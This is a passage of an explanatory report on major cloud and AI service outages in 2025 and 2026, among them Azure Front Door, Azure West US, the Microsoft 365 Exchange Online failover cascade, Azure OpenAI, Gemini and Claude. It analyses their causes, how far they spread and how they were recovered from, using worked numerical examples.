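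Customers had to wait longer to change their settings. Microsoft began working through the queue of changes on 2 November and lifted the last restriction on 5 November. A shop that wanted to point its website at a new server through Front Door may have had to wait a week.

A last known good version can also be slow to restore. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), a public collection of its outage reviews, describes a control plane failure in the East US region on 24 April 2026. Engineers rolled the software in one zone back to its last known good version, and within an hour the control plane there was more than 99% available. But the rollback had not reached every group of servers in the zone, and the problem recurred about six hours later. Some servers also had to rebuild full copies of their data before they could run the older version. The disruption lasted nearly 12 hours.

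Microsoft has changed how Front Door tests settings and how it recovers. Servers now finish all processing, including the clean-up, before a rollout moves on. A separate process on each server, called the Food Taster, loads new settings first and handles no visitor traffic. In a drill in January 2026, engineers gave it faulty settings. It crashed as intended, and the update stopped within about five seconds without harming live traffic. If a server's main process crashes now, the processes that serve visitors keep running on the settings they already have.

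These repairs made changes slower. After the outage, a new setting took about 45 minutes to reach every site, and in March 2026 it still took about 20. That delay is acceptable for most changes, but it may affect a customer trying to block an attack with a new security rule. Microsoft has also moved critical services of its own to a separate set of Front Door servers that run on day-old settings. This gives engineers a day to notice a fault before it reaches those services, but it would not work for customers who need a new rule to take effect the same day.

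### Who lost service worldwide

The Stack reported that Azure's status page marked the problem as critical in every region. Microsoft 365, the Xbox Live gaming service and thousands of customers' websites became very slow, according to InfoQ (2025). Measurements by ThousandEyes (2025) showed that edge servers were refusing connections outright, which suggested bad settings rather than a simple shortage of capacity.

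CRN reports that Alaska Airlines and the American supermarket chain Kroger said they had problems. It also mentions an airport and a large telecoms company, and cites a report in The Independent that the Scottish Parliament suspended voting. Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025) lists Microsoft 365 as degraded at the university until 19:45 local time.

Some people lost services that they didn't know depended on Microsoft. At Net Friends, an IT company in North Carolina, sales staff could not get into HubSpot, a marketing tool from another company, because they logged in to it through Microsoft. Net Friends' chief executive, John Snyder, told CRN that several colleagues found out about such dependencies only that day.

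The Azure portal and some of Microsoft's login services switched to routes that avoided Front Door, but parts of the portal, such as the Marketplace for buying software, had no alternative and kept failing. Customers also had trouble opening support cases, both online and by phone.

### West US, July 2026: a repair to one device

On 23 July 2026, engineers prepared to repair an optical device in the West US region. These devices carry a data centre's traffic over fibre to Microsoft's wide-area network, which connects its regions to each other and to the internet. Software turns a repair request into a list of devices to take out of use. A safety check should then confirm that at least one of the data centre's two redundant paths will stay open.

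According to Microsoft's final review, quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026), a defect in the software that determined the scope of the repair caused it to include every optical device carrying traffic out of the data centre. The safety check passed. At 14:44 the system withdrew the routes, which tell other networks where to send traffic, from all of those devices at once.

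The check had examined each device separately. If two paths have four devices each, removing any one device leaves the other path open, so all eight devices pass, even though removing all of them closes both paths. The check did not test the combined effect because Microsoft's engineers had never expected a single request to cover a whole data centre.

A check of the whole list would have prevented this outage, but it could not have detected the translation error. Suppose an engineer asks to take out one device on path A, and the software lists all four. Path B stays open, so the list passes the check, and the data centre runs without a spare path, which nobody requested. The list alone doesn't reveal the mistake, because the same four devices could be the correct translation of a different request. To find the error, a check has to compare the list with the engineer's original request without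 using the same translation software, which would repeat the mistake.

Cooter (2026), in *Microsoft explains why its West US Azure and cloud services failed*, gave a different order of events the next day, based on Microsoft's preliminary review. In that account, the software added the extra devices after the check, so no check of the original list could have caught them. The final review is the better source, but both versions support checking the exact list of devices immediately before the system acts on it.

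An earlier Azure failure, on 2 February 2026, also began with a wrong list. A recurring job was turning off anonymous access to storage accounts as a security measure. Faulty data led it to include accounts that need such access because new virtual servers download software from them. Microsoft had first released the job region by region, but the faulty data spread the damage to all regions within a short time. Customers in many regions then had trouble creating virtual servers. Testing the action itself would not have revealed the problem, because the error was in which accounts the job selected.

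### Three hours to find the cause

The West US fault was hard to diagnose because the physical links still looked healthy. Outside networks could not reach Azure, so engineers investigated a routing problem on the wide-area network. They stopped all physical work in the region but did not connect the outage with the repair, which had not gone beyond preparatory work. Surfing Complexity guesses that the unfinished repair did not appear in the log of recent changes.

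An automatic recovery system detected the failed devices and tried several times to restore them, but every attempt failed because its commands had to travel over the connection that the fault had cut. AWS's engineers had a similar problem in 2015, when the overload they were trying to relieve blocked their commands.

According to Microsoft's preliminary review, as reported in *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* (Barua, 2026), engineers began reversing the change at 17:45, three hours after it took effect, and the network was back at 18:26. The last Azure services recovered at 19:41, ending an outage of 4 hours 57 minutes.

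Work that stayed inside the region continued throughout. A program there could read a local database and finish its calculation, but a customer elsewhere could not fetch the result. For a website with visitors outside the region, the effect was almost as bad as a power cut. Some connections may still have worked, because an Azure update copied in Alkira's *Networking issues impacting Azure Services in West US* (2026) describes intermittent failures and delays. It is unclear why withdrawing one data centre's routes disrupted a whole region.

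Users reported trouble with Outlook, Teams, OneDrive, Copilot and Xbox Live, according to W.Media's *Microsoft Azure outage* (2026). Barua's company, IncidentHub, monitors suppliers' public status pages, and it counted 19 other services that acknowledged related problems:

- **MongoDB**, which hosts databases, warned in *Cluster connectivity issues in Azure westus* (2026) that customers might be unable to connect and that machines might appear to be down.
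- **Wiz**, a security company, had slow or failing systems in several American data centres.
- **Ellucian** lost a group of products for managing students' finances. Barua could not establish how this affected colleges.
- **MeridianLink**, a software company, opened five separate incidents, one for each affected part of its product.

The outage probably affected more than these 19 services, since many companies don't name their cloud provider when something breaks. Sixteen of the 19 still had open incidents after Azure had fully recovered, but this is only weak evidence of lasting damage because engineers often monitor a repaired system before closing an incident. The delay before the first notice ranged from a few minutes to more than three hours. A late notice could mean either that the trouble started late or that the company was slow to announce it.

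### September 2026: too many restarts at once

The failure on 30 September involved gateways, the machines that connect a company's private network to its servers in Azure. An ExpressRoute gateway, for example, is the Azure end of a private line from a company's office or data centre. Microsoft regularly updates the gateways' operating systems, normally in stages.

A temporary restriction had paused updates for a group of gateways. When it expired, many updates resumed within a short period, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). The gateways restarted and requested their settings from the control plane in their region. An earlier software change had also slowed the control plane's handling of each request.

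The number of requests in progress is the number arriving per second multiplied by the seconds each one takes. Suppose a control plane can work on 100 requests at a time and normally receives 40 a second that take one second each, so it has 40 in progress. If either the arrival rate or the processing time doubles, it has 80. If both double, it needs to work on 160 at once, so a queue forms and keeps growing. Microsoft has not published the real figures, but it blames the same combination of more requests and slower processing.

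Each ExpressRoute gateway has redundant copies, and the update was supposed to restart the second only after the first was working again. But the system marked a restarted copy as healthy before it had recovered its settings and routes. The update then restarted the second copy, and neither could get its settings from the overloaded control plane. As a result, some companies lost the connection between their own networks and Azure.

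After about 30 minutes of failed requests, each affected gateway loaded its own stored copy of the last known good settings and reconnected. The gateways had restarted at different times, so the last of these connections returned at 22:36, about two hours after the trouble began at 20:30. Microsoft does not explain the 30-minute wait. A shorter wait would have reduced the disruption, but stored settings can be out of date, for example if a company has removed a route since the gateway saved them.

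The control plane did not recover by itself. Engineers paused the updates at 21:45 and moved some requests elsewhere, which helped only briefly. They also tried to add capacity, but other platform services hindered this. At 23:55 they linked the overload to the earlier software change. They began reversing the change at 01:15, starting with one region to check that it worked, and finished at 02:15. Until then, customers in the affected regions could not reliably create or change gateways, firewalls and similar services.

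The first reports understated how many regions were affected. CNews' *Microsoft взломала собственные облака, обрушив VPN, VMware и другие сервисы* (2026), a Russian news report from 1 October, counted 18, while Microsoft's final review lists 33. Microsoft planned to have a system in place by the end of October for resuming paused updates in stages, but it does not expect to finish improving its gateway health checks until March 2027. Until then, the staged updates are the main protection against restarting both copies of a gateway too early.

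### Why the reach differed

| | Front Door | West US | Gateways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Worldwide | One region | 33 regions |
| Duration | 8 h 24 min | 4 h 57 min | 5 h 45 min |
| Weakness in the safety check | Waited one minute for a fault that took five | Examined each device separately | Marked gateways healthy before they had their settings |
| Automatic recovery | None usable, because the saved copy contained the fault | Failed, because it needed the broken connection | Restored gateways' connections from local copies |

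Front Door failed everywhere because every edge site needs every customer's settings. The West US fault stayed in one region because the faulty list named only devices at one data centre there. Nothing suggests that Microsoft had confined the defective software to West US, so the same error might have happened elsewhere. In September, each region had its own control plane, but the same update and the same slow software overloaded many of them on the same evening. This was a common-cause failure, since the overload did not have to spread from one region to another.

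The gateways could recover on their own because they stored their settings locally and those settings contained no fault. Front Door's servers also had local copies, but the recovery process discarded them. If September's problem had been a faulty setting that the gateways had already saved, reloading it could have prolonged the failure.

The outages also differed in what customers could have done. Microsoft recommends running important services in several regions, which would have protected against the West US fault if visitors had a working route to the second region. It would not have helped when Front Door failed if all of a website's visitors arrived through Front Door, because they could not reach either region. Microsoft told customers that there was nothing they could have done about the September failure.

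## Microsoft 365, November 2026: rerouted traffic spreads the failure

On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email and calendar service, lost access to their mailboxes, many until the next day. When servers froze under heavy load, Microsoft's failover system sent their traffic to working servers, which then froze too.

The fault was in Microsoft 365's own network gateways, the servers that users' connections pass through on the way to their Exchange Online mailboxes. Exchange Online is part of Microsoft 365, which runs on Microsoft's cloud, but Azure as a whole did not fail. These gateways are different machines from the Azure gateways that had failed in September. By contrast, Microsoft's *MO1181369* (2025) attributes the October 2025 failure of Microsoft 365 to a bad settings change in Azure.

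### A defect dormant since July

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the final report of 20 November, traces the outage to a Windows defect that was present in a configuration Exchange Online used but not in standard Windows. The defect came from a fix that Microsoft made specifically for the gateways and began installing in July. The defect involved a lock, which lets only one task at a time use shared data. Under certain heavy loads, tasks competing for the lock used up the server's processing power and memory until it stopped responding.

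Microsoft had tested the gateways under load, but mostly on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the competition for the lock is worse on machines with more. Suppose each request needs ten milliseconds of one core's time and holds the lock for half a millisecond. The lock then allows at most 2,000 requests a second on any machine. A test machine with eight cores can process only 800 a second, so it never reaches that limit. A machine with 64 cores looks able to process 6,400, and if it receives 3,000, they start to pile up. (These numbers are invented.)

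The staged rollout took several weeks and revealed no problems, and the gateways then ran normally for months. The defect appeared only under an unusual load, so waiting longer at each stage would have helped little, though it would have exposed Azure Front Door's faulty settings in 2025.

That load arrived on 12 November, when North American use reached its daily peak while nearly 14% of the gateways' capacity was out of service. About 15 hours earlier, at 01:07 UTC, Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had automatically moved its traffic onto the gateways that Exchange Online uses.

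Microsoft has given two reasons for the missing capacity. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 15 November, attributes it to an unrelated issue the day before, while the final report attributes it to planned maintenance. The final report is the better source, but the two accounts may be compatible because, according to the preliminary report, routine maintenance was due to return the capacity to service.

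Microsoft says the three conditions together were within the normal operating range and would have been harmless without the defect. That may be right, but Microsoft had had too little spare capacity at least once before. CRN's *Microsoft 365 Nine-Hour-Plus Outage* (2026) describes an outage on 22 January 2026, about six months before the defective update. In a notice copied on a support page by Excel Micro (2026), Microsoft attributed that outage to high load on North American infrastructure while maintenance had reduced its capacity. High load and maintenance could evidently cause an outage without the defective update.

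### How failover spread the failure

Kelly Yeh, president of the Microsoft solution provider Phalanx Technology Group, said during the outage that failover should have protected customers (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft 365 Outage*). Failover did run, and it made the outage much larger. When a gateway stops responding, Microsoft's traffic system sends that gateway's users to healthy ones. This works well if one machine has a broken part, because the others can share its work. But in November, the extra work made the same defect more likely to appear on the servers that received it.

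Suppose five groups of servers can each handle 100 units of work, and each runs at 75% of capacity. Together they carry 375 units. If one group fails, the other four divide its work.

| Groups still working | Load on each |
|---|---|
| 5 | 75% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 3 | 125% |
| 2 | 188% |
| 1 | 375% |

The service can survive the loss of one group but not two. It could survive losing two only if each group ran at no more than 60% of capacity in normal times, which would mean paying for more servers.

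Now suppose 14% of the capacity is already missing, spread evenly over the groups. Each group runs at about 87%, and nobody notices a problem. But if one group fails, the load on the others rises to 109%, because the spare capacity meant for a failure is already making up for the missing servers.

A hidden defect can have the same effect even if every server is in place to start with. If servers freeze above 90% of their supposed capacity, losing one group pushes the other four to 94%, and they all freeze. Anyone who calculated the safety margin from the supposed capacity would have expected the service to cope.

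The first server failures on 12 November were isolated, and automatic repairs fixed them. At 16:03 Microsoft's monitoring detected more users having trouble connecting, and at 16:17 automation began redirecting traffic. Within two hours the defect had appeared throughout the gateways, and at the worst point more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

A failover system can avoid this by rejecting some requests. If each of the four surviving groups accepts no more than 90% of its capacity, they handle 360 of the 375 units, and 4% of requests get an error. With three groups left, 28% of requests fail instead of nearly all of them. But the limit has to be lower than the load at which servers fail, and in November Microsoft did not know that its July update had changed that load.

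The outage was both a common-cause failure and a cascade, because the gateways shared a defect and the redirected traffic triggered it on one server after another.

### Why the barriers did not hold

Microsoft divides the gateways into thousands of "capacity units", each with its own servers and network equipment, and groups the units into regions. Barriers between the units should confine a failure to where it starts. Engineers call these barriers bulkheads, after the walls that stop a leak in one part of a ship from flooding the rest.

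The cascade spread worldwide because the bulkheads did not stop it. In its preliminary report, Microsoft blamed this failure on "a separate issue" that it did not identify. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) lists "a failed containment system" as a cause, alongside the bug and the reduced capacity.

Microsoft's preliminary description fits at least two explanations. A fault may have disabled a limit on traffic between units, or the limit may have worked for small failures but allowed too much through in a large one. The second would be harder to repair, because bulkheads and failover work against each other. If 1,000 units share the work and one fails, spreading its traffic over the rest adds only 0.1% to their load. If 200 fail, it adds 25%. Always permitting sharing is therefore dangerous when many units fail, but never permitting it would needlessly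 cut off users when only one does. A sensible compromise might let each unit accept a small, fixed amount of extra traffic and refuse the rest.

Microsoft had one separation that worked, a second gateway system that it describes as independent of the first and different in design. Teams, OneDrive, SharePoint and the Office apps moved to it and partly recovered early, and Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage. As with Monzo's backup bank, the different design made a shared defect less likely. But Exchange Online could not move, for what Microsoft calls "scale reasons", presumably because the second system did not have enough capacity. This left the service that most needed an alternative without one, even though the same pair of gateway systems had allowed Teams to add to the load that morning.

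### Nearly 24 hours

The outage officially lasted 23 hours 50 minutes, from 16:20 on 12 November to 16:10 on 13 November, over nine hours longer than AWS's Virginia outage in 2025. The times below come from Microsoft's preliminary report, Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) and 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

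| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 16:20 | Official start |
| 19:20 | Engineers have worked out that the high load comes from missing servers |
| 22:00 | Restarts and attempted workarounds have not solved the problem |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers begin installing the fix |
| 14:17 | Webmail is back to normal worldwide |
| 16:10 | Official end |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

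Engineers spent part of the first three hours on a misleading symptom. Traffic redirected from failed servers can look much like a rush of new users when measured at a server that is still working. Engineers had to look at the whole system to see that total traffic had not risen and that fewer servers were working.

Restarting servers did not help at first, because the waiting traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they returned, much like the congestive collapse at AWS. In the example, if one group came back alone, it would receive all 375 units, and four groups would have to return together to handle them. Microsoft's engineers took a similar approach, removing large groups of servers from service, sometimes more than half a region, installing the fix and then returning them. They started with Asia Pacific, then moved to Europe.

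The age of the defect also slowed the repair. Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna wrote that the normal tools for undoing a change could not quickly reverse one from several months earlier (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). Engineers had to prepare a new update that restored the old behaviour, and 15 hours passed before they began installing it. Google had recovered faster in June 2025 partly because its new code had an emergency switch.

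Some customers recovered well before the outage officially ended. Redmond, who writes about Microsoft 365 for IT staff, reports in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (2026) that email started arriving again at around 10:00 on 13 November, after nearly 18 hours. Redmond calls the outage one of the biggest in the suite's history.

In its first public explanation, on 13 November, Microsoft blamed an earlier network capacity upgrade and a recent network change, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide*. Two days later it blamed the July defect instead. Early accounts of Azure's failures had also needed correction, so it is wise to wait for the final report before deciding what a provider should repair.

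### Who lost email

After 12 hours the outage had reached 74 countries, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage passes 12 hours*. Information Age puts the number of affected accounts in the millions, including those of government agencies. Deutscher gives more detail about particular sectors:

- **Courts and local government:** several American municipalities had technical problems, and courts delayed a number of cases.
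- **Health:** Britain's National Pharmacy Association warned that prescriptions might take longer to process. Hospitals also had trouble.
- **Transport and education:** the outage affected public transport agencies and schools.
- **Business:** the vehicle maker Workhorse postponed its earnings call from Friday to Monday. The shipping company Maersk and the stock exchange operator Euronext told customers about communications problems.

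These examples mostly involve delayed work. Euronext's communications problem, for instance, does not mean that trading stopped. Organisations that ran Exchange on their own servers could still use their mailboxes, but their messages to people on Exchange Online could arrive late.

Some emails bounced and never reached their recipients, according to the final report described in Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026). Office Watch had reported on 16 November that no email had been lost, because Microsoft had allowed extra time for delivery.

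The effect on OpenAI and Anthropic was probably narrow. Both companies offer connectors, which let an AI assistant use a person's email, calendar or files in Microsoft 365. Mawson (2026), in *Friday the 13th delivers tech horror show*, reports that connector failures caused intermittent faults in Claude and ChatGPT. Waje (2026), in *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts Outlook, Teams, AI services*, also reports that only services relying on the connectors were affected. A user who asked Claude to search an inbox might have got an error, but one who pasted in a document should still have got an answer. Google's outage in June 2025 was more serious for Anthropic.

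Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, had a similar problem with features that used Exchange data. Deutscher reports that Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and AI agents as the cause of the outage.

### When the response runs on the failed service

Many organisations use email to tell staff about problems, call in the people who can fix them and warn customers. When email fails, they lose it just when they need it for those tasks. Messageware, which sells security products for email servers, made this point after an earlier Microsoft 365 outage in 2026 and advised IT teams to keep a communication channel that doesn't depend on the suite.

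Suppose a hospital's plan for a computer failure tells managers to email the on-call staff, whose phone numbers are in a shared Outlook address book. In November, the email might have arrived hours late, and the managers might not have been able to look up the numbers. A printed list and a phone would have avoided both problems. The hospital could also have used Teams, which mostly worked, but staff would have had to know to look there, and nobody could have been sure on Thursday evening that it would stay up.

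It is unclear whether any organisation had this kind of emergency. Deutscher names hospitals and transport agencies among those affected but doesn't say which communications they lost. The clearest harm in these accounts is to ordinary work such as court hearings and company announcements.

A second email provider gives limited protection, because the recipient also needs a working service. A company with a spare Google account could have emailed its staff's personal addresses, but not reliably a supplier on Exchange Online. Intune, which IT staff use to manage employees' phones and computers, also had problems, so some companies might have struggled to install a replacement app once the outage began. They would have done better to choose a backup channel and install it in advance.

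Microsoft posted updates about the outage on X, but it published the full preliminary report in an admin centre that only customers' account administrators can open. A hospital manager or court clerk without that access had to rely on the IT department, news reports or copies posted online.

### The repairs still to come

Engineers removed the defect from the gateways during the recovery. According to 365Fanatic, the further steps in Microsoft's final report run into 2027, and some had no date when the report came out. Microsoft also declared an internal "Code Red" after the outage (Hale, 2026, *Microsoft declared an internal 'Code Red' after historic M365 outage*). This suggests that Microsoft is treating the repairs as urgent, but it doesn't give customers a date to plan around.

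Load tests on newer machines would help Microsoft find similar defects earlier. Working bulkheads are more important, because they can limit the damage from a defect that nobody has found. If Microsoft removes only the July defect, another fault that appears under heavy load could spread through the gateways the same way, much as new triggers kept causing outages in AWS's Virginia region.

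## Azure OpenAI, March and September 2026: failures inside a shared AI service

Azure OpenAI lets companies use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. In March 2026 one of those models, GPT-5.2, failed in seven regions for about 20 hours. In September a wider range of AI services failed for nearly six hours, but only in the Sweden Central region. Both failures began outside the models. A mismatch between settings and software caused the first, and an overloaded service that looks up customers' accounts caused the second.

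### How a hosted model answers a request

A company that uses a hosted model sends text to the provider over the internet. The service first checks the company's account to see which models the company may use, with what settings and up to what quota. A router then sends the request to a group of machines with room for it, where a model engine, the software that runs the model on specialised chips, produces the reply.

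Azure OpenAI has engines in many regions, and customers choose how widely their requests can be routed. A "Regional" deployment uses one region, a "Data Zone" deployment uses several within a larger area, and a "Global" deployment can use regions around the world. Data Zone and Global deployments can more easily survive the loss of a region, but only if the router has accurate data on which regions have spare capacity.

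Spare capacity is also harder to find for AI services than for ordinary websites. ThousandEyes, quoted by Millward, points out that the hardware for running AI models is specialised, expensive and limited, so a provider can't add capacity as quickly as it can add web servers.

Different models can have different engines and settings, so a bad setting can stop one model in many regions, as happened in March. But the models share the account lookup, and if that service fails, many models in a region can stop working, as in September.

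### March: settings the engines did not support

On 9 March an update to GPT-5.2 switched on features meant to make the service more efficient and resilient. The engine software in use did not support them yet, so engines with the new settings could not process requests correctly. According to Microsoft, the disruption lasted 20 hours 12 minutes, from 23:20 UTC until 19:32 the next day. It affected two American regions and one each in Australia, South Korea, Norway, Sweden and Britain. All the other GPT models kept working.

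Microsoft had released the update in stages, but the early stages had too few engines running the model for the fault to show up. Suppose the new settings break one request in 20, and the first stage handles only 20 requests before the rollout continues. The chance that none of them fails is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 200 requests it would be less than 1 in 28,000. (Microsoft has not published the real numbers.)

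Azure Front Door's test stage in 2025 had enough servers but was too short. For GPT-5.2, a longer test stage might have helped a little, but Microsoft chose to put more engines in the early stages and expected to finish by June 2026. That fix is probably expensive because of what the chips cost.

Microsoft's monitoring took 59 minutes to detect the problem because many of the failed requests returned error code 400, which normally means that the customer sent a badly formed request. Microsoft had not set its monitoring to check whether its own faults were causing these errors. Hundreds of unrelated customers are unlikely to start making the same mistake with the same model in the same hour, so a sudden rise in these errors probably indicates a fault in the service. Microsoft has since added an alert for unusual numbers of them.

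Engineers began by writing a correction. Three hours later they decided that restoring the earlier settings would be faster, and they started at 03:18. The restoration took until 18:00 to finish in every region, and Microsoft does not explain why. It has since trained its engineers to recognise which changes they can reverse quickly.

A second fault slowed the recovery. The router relies on a measurement system that reports each region's capacity. An unrelated problem had left those reports incomplete, so the router sent too much traffic to a few regions while others had room.

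Suppose ten regions can each handle 100 requests a second, and 700 arrive each second. If the router spreads them evenly, each region gets 70 and can answer them all. If the router has reports from only five regions, it sends 140 to each of those five. Each has to reject 40, or 29%, while the other five regions sit idle. Customers whose requests are rejected get error code 429, "too many requests", even if they have sent no more than usual.

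Engineers discovered the incomplete reports at 10:55, but full information did not return until 19:30. Microsoft now keeps a last known good copy of the routing data to use when the live reports fail. This should help if the reports disappear on an ordinary day, but it may help less during a recovery, when capacity changes from hour to hour and an old copy could direct requests to a region that is still broken.

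### September: an empty cache in Sweden Central

A cache stores recently used data so that a program doesn't have to fetch it again. Several of Microsoft's internal services cache account details, so they rarely need to query the regional lookup service. At 09:38 UTC on 29 September, Microsoft began a planned update of one of these services in Sweden Central, and the update emptied that service's caches at the busiest time of day. Two other defects made most lookups skip the caches. Microsoft reports that by 10:00 the lookup service was receiving about 20 times its normal traffic.

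This could happen without customers sending any more requests. If a cache answers 95% of lookups, the service behind it normally handles the other 5%. When the cache is empty, that service has to handle all of them, 20 times as many as usual. With a cache that answers 99%, the increase would be a hundredfold, so a very effective cache can hide how little the service behind it could handle alone. Microsoft does not say what share of lookups its caches answered.

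The surge then turned into a loop:

1. The lookup service has a cache of its own in front of its database. This cache reached its limit and slowed down.
2. Slow replies kept network connections open for longer, and customers' programs added to the load by retrying. The lookup service ran out of connections.
3. Copies of the service could no longer reach the database, although the database was healthy.
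4. An automatic health check tested whether each copy could connect to the database. The copies failed the test, so the system restarted them.
5. While they restarted, the remaining copies had more work, and more of them ran out of connections.

Restarting a program does not help if it is only waiting for something else. Engineers changed the number of copies and gave them more computing power and memory, but this did not help much. At 15:40 they changed the health check so that it no longer depended on the database. The restarts stopped, and service was back to normal at 15:58.

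Engineers did not identify the update that caused the surge until 16:30, after the outage was over. They had checked for recent changes to Azure OpenAI at 11:21, but the update was to a different internal service, which may be why they missed it.

A copy that has really lost its database now passes the new health check, so it may keep receiving requests it can't answer. A common solution is to use separate checks for deciding whether to restart a copy and whether to send it requests. Microsoft is also limiting how much traffic the lookup service accepts, which would slow a similar surge whatever caused it.

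### Gemini's two failures

Google's AI assistant, Gemini, had a very similar failure on 10 June 2026. For nearly seven hours, about half of users' prompts produced an error. Google traces the problem to a database of the tools Gemini can use. The database was already close to its limit when requests increased. Many entries had the same field blank, and the database stored these together, so a small part of it received most of the traffic.

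The cache in front of the database kept each entry for only one minute. As the database began to fail, the cache could not refill, so more requests went to the database. Google says the cache fell to answering only 50% of lookups, while calls to the database rose more than tenfold. If total lookups stayed about the same, the cache must normally have answered more than 95%, so Gemini had much the same hidden weakness as Sweden Central.

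Google limited traffic to the overloaded part, spread out the blank entries and extended the life of cached entries to 20 minutes. A change to a tool may now take up to 20 minutes to appear, which seems a minor drawback.

Google reports that the high error rate lasted 6 hours 55 minutes and that full recovery took 14 hours 49 minutes. ThousandEyes' *Google Gemini Outage Analysis* (2026) helps explain the gap, because it recorded a second period of trouble from about 21:15 to 23:15 UTC, nearly four hours after Gemini had apparently recovered.

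An earlier failure, on 27 February, affected all the Gemini models that Google sells to software developers. According to Google Cloud (2026), a settings change disrupted the safety filter that the models share. The disruption lasted just under two hours and mainly affected the United States and the "global" address that many customers use. Engineers ended it by reversing the change and adding capacity.

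Customers who had paid for reserved capacity also got errors, though most of theirs stopped 20 minutes earlier. Reserved capacity is little help if requests can't get through the filter. Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2026) also reports that Google's own customer support assistant failed because it runs on Gemini.

Switching off a broken safety filter would restore service faster but would let unfiltered requests and answers through. Google does not mention doing this in its report. It is sensible for a provider to refuse to run its models without the filter, but the filter then has to be at least as reliable as the models.

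### Claude in August

Anthropic's failures in August 2026 were more frequent but mostly shorter. Anthropic (2026) reported problems on ten of the 14 days from 12 to 25 August, including nine days in a row. In a longer failure on 5 August, four Claude models had errors for about seven hours, according to Pulsetic's *Degraded performance of multiple models* (2026).

Anthropic's notices give almost no causes, but they show which parts failed together. On 24 August several models had errors for nearly three hours, which suggests a problem in something they share, such as a router or a group of machines. On 16 August people had trouble logging in, whichever model they wanted. On 19 August, by contrast, the notices named only Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Switching from one Claude model to another would have protected a customer on some of these days but not on others. On 14 August some people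 could not reach the status page either, because of an invalid security certificate.

Anthropic reported 99.36% availability for Claude.ai and 99.46% for its API over the 90 days to 26 August. The Claude.ai figure is equivalent to almost 14 hours of complete failure. GPT-5.2 customers on Azure may have had more downtime than that in a single day in March, although Microsoft notes that not every customer was affected for the whole 20 hours.

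### Three companies in one morning

On 3 September 2026, Claude, ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok had outages at about the same time. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* puts the start of Claude's errors at about 13:23 UTC and Grok's at 13:30. ChatGPT's trouble began more than an hour later. Some people also reported problems with Gemini, but Google did not acknowledge any.

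Claude and Grok may well have failed for the same reason. SpaceXAI confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Anthropic rents Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, for $1.25 billion a month, according to Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026), citing Bloomberg. But Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue" without naming a supplier, and Xinhua found no public confirmation of a common cause.

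OpenAI blamed a routing error that lasted from about 14:43 to 15:17, so its outage was probably a coincidence. People who could not use Claude may instead have moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

In *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, Ticong (2026) notes that switching models helps little when several services fail together. A company that kept Grok as its backup for Claude would have had neither that morning, even though competing companies make them.

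### Which clouds the AI companies use

OpenAI and Anthropic both rent computing from several suppliers. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists contracts worth $730 billion for OpenAI and $672 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI's largest contracts are with Oracle, at about $300 billion, and Microsoft, at $250 billion. The totals are rough because they include upper limits that the companies may never reach. They cover spending over many years and don't show where a particular model runs today.

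| Company | Where its computing comes from | Large clouds that sell its models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and smaller suppliers | Azure, AWS, Google Cloud |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX | Azure, AWS, Google Cloud |
| Google | Mainly its own data centres | Google Cloud |

OpenAI is still adding suppliers. In November 2026 it agreed to take 457 megawatts of capacity from TensorWave over six years, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026). That capacity uses AMD chips, so it could also protect OpenAI from a fault specific to Nvidia chips.

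A company with several suppliers can still find it hard to leave one of them. AIStockWire describes $442 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, including minimum-spend deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic has to pay these three even if it does not use the computing. It can end a contract if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, but an ordinary outage might not qualify.

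Customers can now get OpenAI's models from more cloud providers than they could in March. Microsoft's exclusive licence ended earlier in 2026, and the models reached Google Cloud in October, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026). OpenAI (2026) wrote on 1 December that its models had been on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for using AI models, for less than six months. Customers therefore could not get GPT-5.2 from Bedrock when it failed on Azure in March. During the September failure, they could have used an OpenAI model on Bedrock if they had already set up an account.

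Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy*, reports that OpenAI now sells through the marketplaces of AWS, Google Cloud and Oracle. A company that buys ChatGPT this way may get its bill from AWS, but its copy of ChatGPT does not necessarily run there.

An AI product can also fail when its cloud provider does, even if the model behind it is working. When AWS's Virginia region lost its database addresses in October 2025, the AI search service Perplexity went down, and its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, blamed AWS. Claude's file uploads had failed in a similar way during Google's outage four months earlier.

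### Two clouds or two models

A company that wants a backup can buy the same model from a second cloud or use a different model, and the two options protect against different faults.

| Fault | Another model on the same cloud | The same model on another cloud | A different model on another cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad settings for one model, as in March | Works | Probably works | Works |
| Account lookup fails in a region, as in September | Fails in that region | Works | Works |
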